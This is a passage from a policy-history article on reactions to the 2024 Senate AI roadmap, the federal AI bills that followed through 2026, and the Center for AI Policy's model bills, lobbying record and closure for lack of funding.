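| Who | Date (2024) | Verdict | Main complaint | Remedy sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | 16 May | A roadmap with "no destination" | No draft legislation | RAAIA |
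| Gastfriend, ARI | 15 May | "Important step forward" | None about the roadmap | Full NIST funding, then legislation |
| Tegmark, FLI | 16 May | "Good step in the right direction" | Too little action so far | "Commonsense regulation", soon |
| Future of Life Institute policy team | 17 June | Good questions, not enough urgency | Leaving the frameworks to committees | Licences, audits, strict liability, a central authority |
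| Mowshowitz | Late May | "Hard not to consider this a win" | Evasive wording and a risk of trusting tests too much | Tests combined with other safeguards |
| Kak and West, AI Now | By 16 May | End of a "stalling tactic" | Industry influence and who would get the money | Enforceable rules, with proof of safety before release |
| EPIC | 15 May | A plan for developing AI, not regulating it | $32 billion with few safeguards | Regulation of existing harms |
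| Givens, Center for Democracy and Technology | By 16 May | Right about the risks, but not enough | Investment without guardrails | Laws on privacy, civil rights and testing |
| Mittelsteadt, Mercatus Center | By 16 May | Mixed | Too much attention to "apocalyptic" risks | A focus on innovation and measurable problems |
| Thierer, R Street | May | Mostly relieved | Too few existing barriers removed | Limits on the executive branch's discretion over AI |
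| Cowen | 23 May | Evidence that the safety movement was finished | None about the roadmap | Release systems and improve them in use |

FLI and ARI did not explain why they were more positive than CAIP, but access to the senators may be one reason. Tegmark had attended a forum and CAIP's staff had not, and people who hope to be invited again have a reason to be polite. Access did not guarantee praise, however. Wiley had also taken part in the discussions, as had the racial justice group Color of Change, whose president told Roll Call that Schumer was "not taking AI seriously".

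Tactics probably mattered as well. ARI was lobbying for NIST's budget, so it could use the roadmap immediately. FLI could present its own proposals as a way to carry out the senators' plan, which was easier after praising it. CAIP had a finished bill that needed a sponsor, and the roadmap did not help it find one because it sent everything back to committees.

The groups also judged the roadmap by different standards, which may be the main reason their responses differed. Green-Lowe compared it with draft legislation, while Mowshowitz compared it with what he had expected and was pleasantly surprised. Mowshowitz, for example, listed the clause on testing before release among the important safety proposals, as "requiring safety testing of frontier models before release", although the senators had asked only for a framework on when to require it. *Senate's AI Roadmap Released*, in the libertarian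 magazine Reason, approved of the same clause for the opposite reason, describing it as a more sensible alternative to making companies submit new AI products to government safety checks.

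## What Congress and CAIP did after May 2024

Green-Lowe said the roadmap had no destination. By December 2026, Congress had fully carried out one of the eight proposals in the table below, a law against sexual deepfakes, which had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

| What the senators proposed | Furthest step by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI | About $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, on CSIS's count | Far short |
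| The CREATE AI Act (S. 2714) | Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 31 July 2024; House members reintroduced it as H.R. 2385 in March 2025 | Not law |
| Support for the AI Safety Institute, which S. 4178 would have written into law | Senate Commerce Committee approved S. 4178 on 31 July 2024; four senators reintroduced it in February 2026 | Not law |
| A federal data privacy law | A House committee cancelled its vote on the American Privacy Rights Act (H.R. 8818) on 27 June 2024 | Not law |
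| Law on non-consensual intimate images and deepfakes | President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act (S. 146) on 19 May 2025 | Law |
| A framework for requiring tests before release | Senators introduced S. 5616 in December 2024 and S. 2938 in September 2025 | No requirement |
| An analysis of AGI and its risks | The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 (Public Law 119-60) created a Pentagon committee to study it | Partly done |
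| A look at security mechanisms built into chips | Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act (S. 1705) in May 2025 | Not law |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. The roadmap seems to deserve little credit for the law, since the four senators had only asked committees to consider such legislation. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, who were not in the working group, introduced the bill a month after the roadmap, and it became law during the next Congress.

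The AGI study is closer to what the senators wanted. Congress told the Defense Department to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI, and to report on it in early 2027. But the committee's job is to advise the military, whereas the roadmap asked for a definition and a policy for the whole government.

Congress never passed the emergency funding that Schumer had described. It would have had to raise spending almost tenfold from CSIS's figure for 2025 to reach the $32 billion planned for 2026.

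### What happened to the AI Safety Institute

The institute continued to operate without a law establishing it, so the administration could decide its name and purpose. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It kept testing models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology through voluntary agreements with companies. It also took on the job of resisting foreign regulations that the administration considered burdensome to American firms.

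The legislation on offer was modest. For example, the U.S. Congress' *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), a House bill from September, would have authorised $10 million for a similar centre for one year and closed it after six years. Companies would not have had to share any data with the centre, and no government agency could have used any data they did share to regulate them. Even so, the bill did not become law.

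Senators again including Todd Young, one of the roadmap's four authors, reintroduced the Senate version in February 2026. They now wanted the bill, which the roadmap had cited, to authorise CAISI, according to the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Senators Reintroduce Bill to Accelerate AI Innovation, Strengthen U.S. Leadership* (2026).

### Why so little passed

Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, put part of the blame on Schumer's closed meetings. They run the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which is separate from CAIP, and had asked Schumer in June 2023 to open the meetings to the public. In their view, the closed meetings left the press and the public with little understanding of the proposals or why they mattered. Bills on deceptive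 election material, political advertising, high-risk AI and personal data then failed despite support from both parties.

Secrecy can only partly explain why the AI bills stalled, since the Commerce Committee approved its bills in public in July 2024 and they stalled anyway. Green-Lowe had reason to criticise the roadmap, but in May 2025 he said that wars, leadership fights, the budget and the presidential election had distracted Congress, and that it had passed far fewer bills than usual on any subject. He expected the moderate AI bills to pass once Congress turned its attention to them, which had not happened by the end of 2026.

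In 2025, Green-Lowe also complained that Congress had given catastrophic risk too little weight, a point he had left out of the original statement. He wrote that Congress had spent much of two years on two non-binding reports, presumably the roadmap and the House AI task force's December 2024 report. He said the words "existential" and "alignment" appeared only in two footnotes, cited to dismiss existential risk. That is wrong about the roadmap, where "existential" appears in the summary of the eighth forum and the senators did not dismiss the risk. His broader point, that neither report proposed a draft law on the risk, is true of the roadmap.

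### Attempts at a federal safety law

The first serious Senate bill on catastrophic risk after the roadmap came from a different group of senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King. They introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616) in December 2024, based on a two-page framework they had published in April, a month before the roadmap. The bill would have created an office in the Commerce Department to check whether developers of the most advanced models had safeguards against their use in biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. Developers would have needed to pass this check before releasing a model.

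Green-Lowe thought the bill was too narrow because it did nothing about AI systems that pursue goals of their own. The senators also introduced it too late to pass, about two weeks before the end of that Congress, when all unfinished bills expire, and Romney was retiring.

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). It would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to an Energy Department testing programme before deploying them, and fine those that refused at least $1 million a day. Of the federal bills introduced in Congress, it is probably one of the closest to what CAIP wanted. A year later, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation.

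House members tried to combine safety rules with a pause on state regulation, which the AI industry wanted. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group also thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

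Senators discussed a similar trade in September. Their draft would have put a "duty of care" on AI developers and let the commerce secretary demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), it would also have let the government block unsafe models and made federal law override state AI laws.

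This went well beyond the roadmap's request for a framework. It fell short of RAAIA, CAIP's bill, but senators from both parties were now negotiating over the power to stop a release, which was central to that bill.

Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election. Other proposals, including John Kennedy's "AI kill switch" bill and Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, had no date for a vote either (Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

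### The position at the end of 2026

Developers of the most capable models still have no general federal duty to test them before release. The Republican-led Congress mostly promoted AI development and declined to pass restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and plan to introduce many AI bills when they take over in January. In exit polls that Hickok and Rotenberg cite, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

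Schumer's record is now part of the contest for majority leader, in which Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is challenging him. According to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026), Van Hollen has promised to advance bills that require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and hold developers liable for the risks they create. He was replying to a fellow Democrat, John Hickenlooper, who had told both candidates that the Senate was "acting too slowly". In his letter (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026), Hickenlooper asked for a "day-one plan" for regulation and suggested a select committee on AI. He also wanted senators to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human direction.

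In September, Schumer asked for a classified briefing for all senators on how the administration was testing powerful models (*Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026)). The request is reasonable, though the roadmap process began in much the same way.

A new majority does not guarantee a law. Hickenlooper expected the Democrats to have at most 56 seats, but most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expected strong opposition from the Trump administration, which favours a hands-off policy. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump's opposition to regulation was already making agreement harder in September. FLI's fear that the committee process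 would take too long looks well founded so far.

### CAIP asks for less

CAIP lowered its own demands soon after criticising the senators. In *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan*, published on 24 July 2024, it accepted that the election and a short congressional calendar made major legislation difficult. Schumer's defenders had said much the same in May.

The plan had three short proposals that CAIP hoped both parties could support. Congress would write cybersecurity standards for AI into law, require preparation for AI emergencies, and protect, and perhaps pay, whistleblowers who reported dangers at AI companies. None of the proposals would have required a company to get permission to train or release a model. CAIP kept RAAIA as its larger goal and used the plan with congressional offices that were not ready for RAAIA.

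In April 2025 it replaced RAAIA with the Responsible AI Act (RAIA). Green-Lowe described the new version as more friendly to Republicans, with more work for private auditors and less for the bureaucracy. The main changes were these:

| | 2024 model bill (RAAIA) | 2025 model bill (RAIA) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Some duties from 10²⁴ FLOP; permits for high-concern systems | General-purpose AI developers that spend at least $1 billion on training |
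| Who checks safety | A panel of government "AI Judges" | Independent auditors, whose work a new Frontier AI Administration reviews |
| Permits | Hardware, training, possession of weights, deployment | Deployment |
| Chips | Paperwork for individual listed chips | Reports from wholesalers that sell at least 100 AI chips in a quarter; security rules for large data centres |
| Private lawsuits | No need to prove negligence | A standard of care; groups can sue over at least $1 billion in tangible damage |

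The right-hand column combines the Center for AI Policy's (2025) description with Green-Lowe's. Several changes answer objections to RAAIA, including Mowshowitz's about the compute threshold and Chilson's about chip sales.

The new spending threshold is very high, however. The company in the earlier example wanted to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. If one advanced chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the run needs roughly 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. The company would have needed four permits under RAAIA, but it would have been exempt from RAIA if it spent nothing else on training.

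CAIP also seems to have dropped the training permit. The remaining protections against harm before release were the data-centre rules and the emergency powers, which would let the government step in if a system was already escaping human control. Even so, CAIP called RAIA "something like the minimum set of policies" needed for a reasonable chance of survival.

### Whether CAIP moved any offices

CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years. Better evidence of its influence is Green-Lowe's claim that three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, for example to strengthen a safety office or keep its officials financially independent. He would not name the offices, because doing so would break Washington's norms, and none of the bills passed, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

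CAIP endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices quoted it in their press releases. It was the only group listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for DNA suppliers to vet their customers. Tom Kean Jr., a Republican congressman whom CAIP had endorsed, later wrote to AI companies about their safety commitments in language that Green-Lowe thought echoed CAIP's candidate survey.

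These examples suggest that some offices took CAIP seriously on small matters, but no member of Congress is known to have introduced either of its model bills. Van Hollen's call for independent evaluation resembles RAIA, but FLI and others had asked for similar audits, and there is no evidence that he got the idea from CAIP. CAIP made its influence harder to trace by telling offices they could use its text without credit. A CAIP staff member concluded in September 2025 that "we don't really know" whether the organization had made a difference.

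### Why CAIP closed

CAIP needed about $1.6 million a year to pay for a ten-person team. In May 2025 it had around $150,000 left, and Green-Lowe warned that it would have to close unless it found more money within 30 days. It shut down later that year.

The shortage surprised him because in 2024 several donors had written six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call, and his difficulty had been finding people to hire. In 2025 funding fell by more than half. Eight organisations and individuals declined to fund CAIP, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, all of which fund work on AI safety.

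According to Green-Lowe, none of these funders gave him a specific criticism of CAIP's work. Some said that other projects looked more promising or that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer. Others had heard from third parties that CAIP was not a good use of money. He came to believe that funders favoured research over advocacy and judged applications without written criteria. He also thought they had read too much into the departure of his co-founder, Thomas Larsen, in spring 2024. Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and wanted to return to research and writing.

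Readers of his appeal suggested two other reasons: hostile press coverage of donors who paid for AI lobbying, and funders' financial ties to AI companies. They had no evidence that either had affected a decision about CAIP.

The staff member who looked back in September agreed that funders set too high a bar for advocacy, but put more of the blame on CAIP. People familiar with the funders had said that CAIP's own shortcomings were the main problem. CAIP had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff also disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. This account is more convincing than Green-Lowe's alone because it explains why funders might have turned against CAIP in particular while ARI, another advocacy group, received a large grant from Open Philanthropy's main donor.

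Green-Lowe had never expected Congress to pass his bill quickly. He thought a disaster or near miss would eventually prompt it to act, and that someone should have a finished bill and good contacts ready by then. He believed the AI safety movement had wasted such a chance in spring 2023 because it had neither. CAIP had been closed for about a year when senators began negotiating in September 2026 over a power to block unsafe models.
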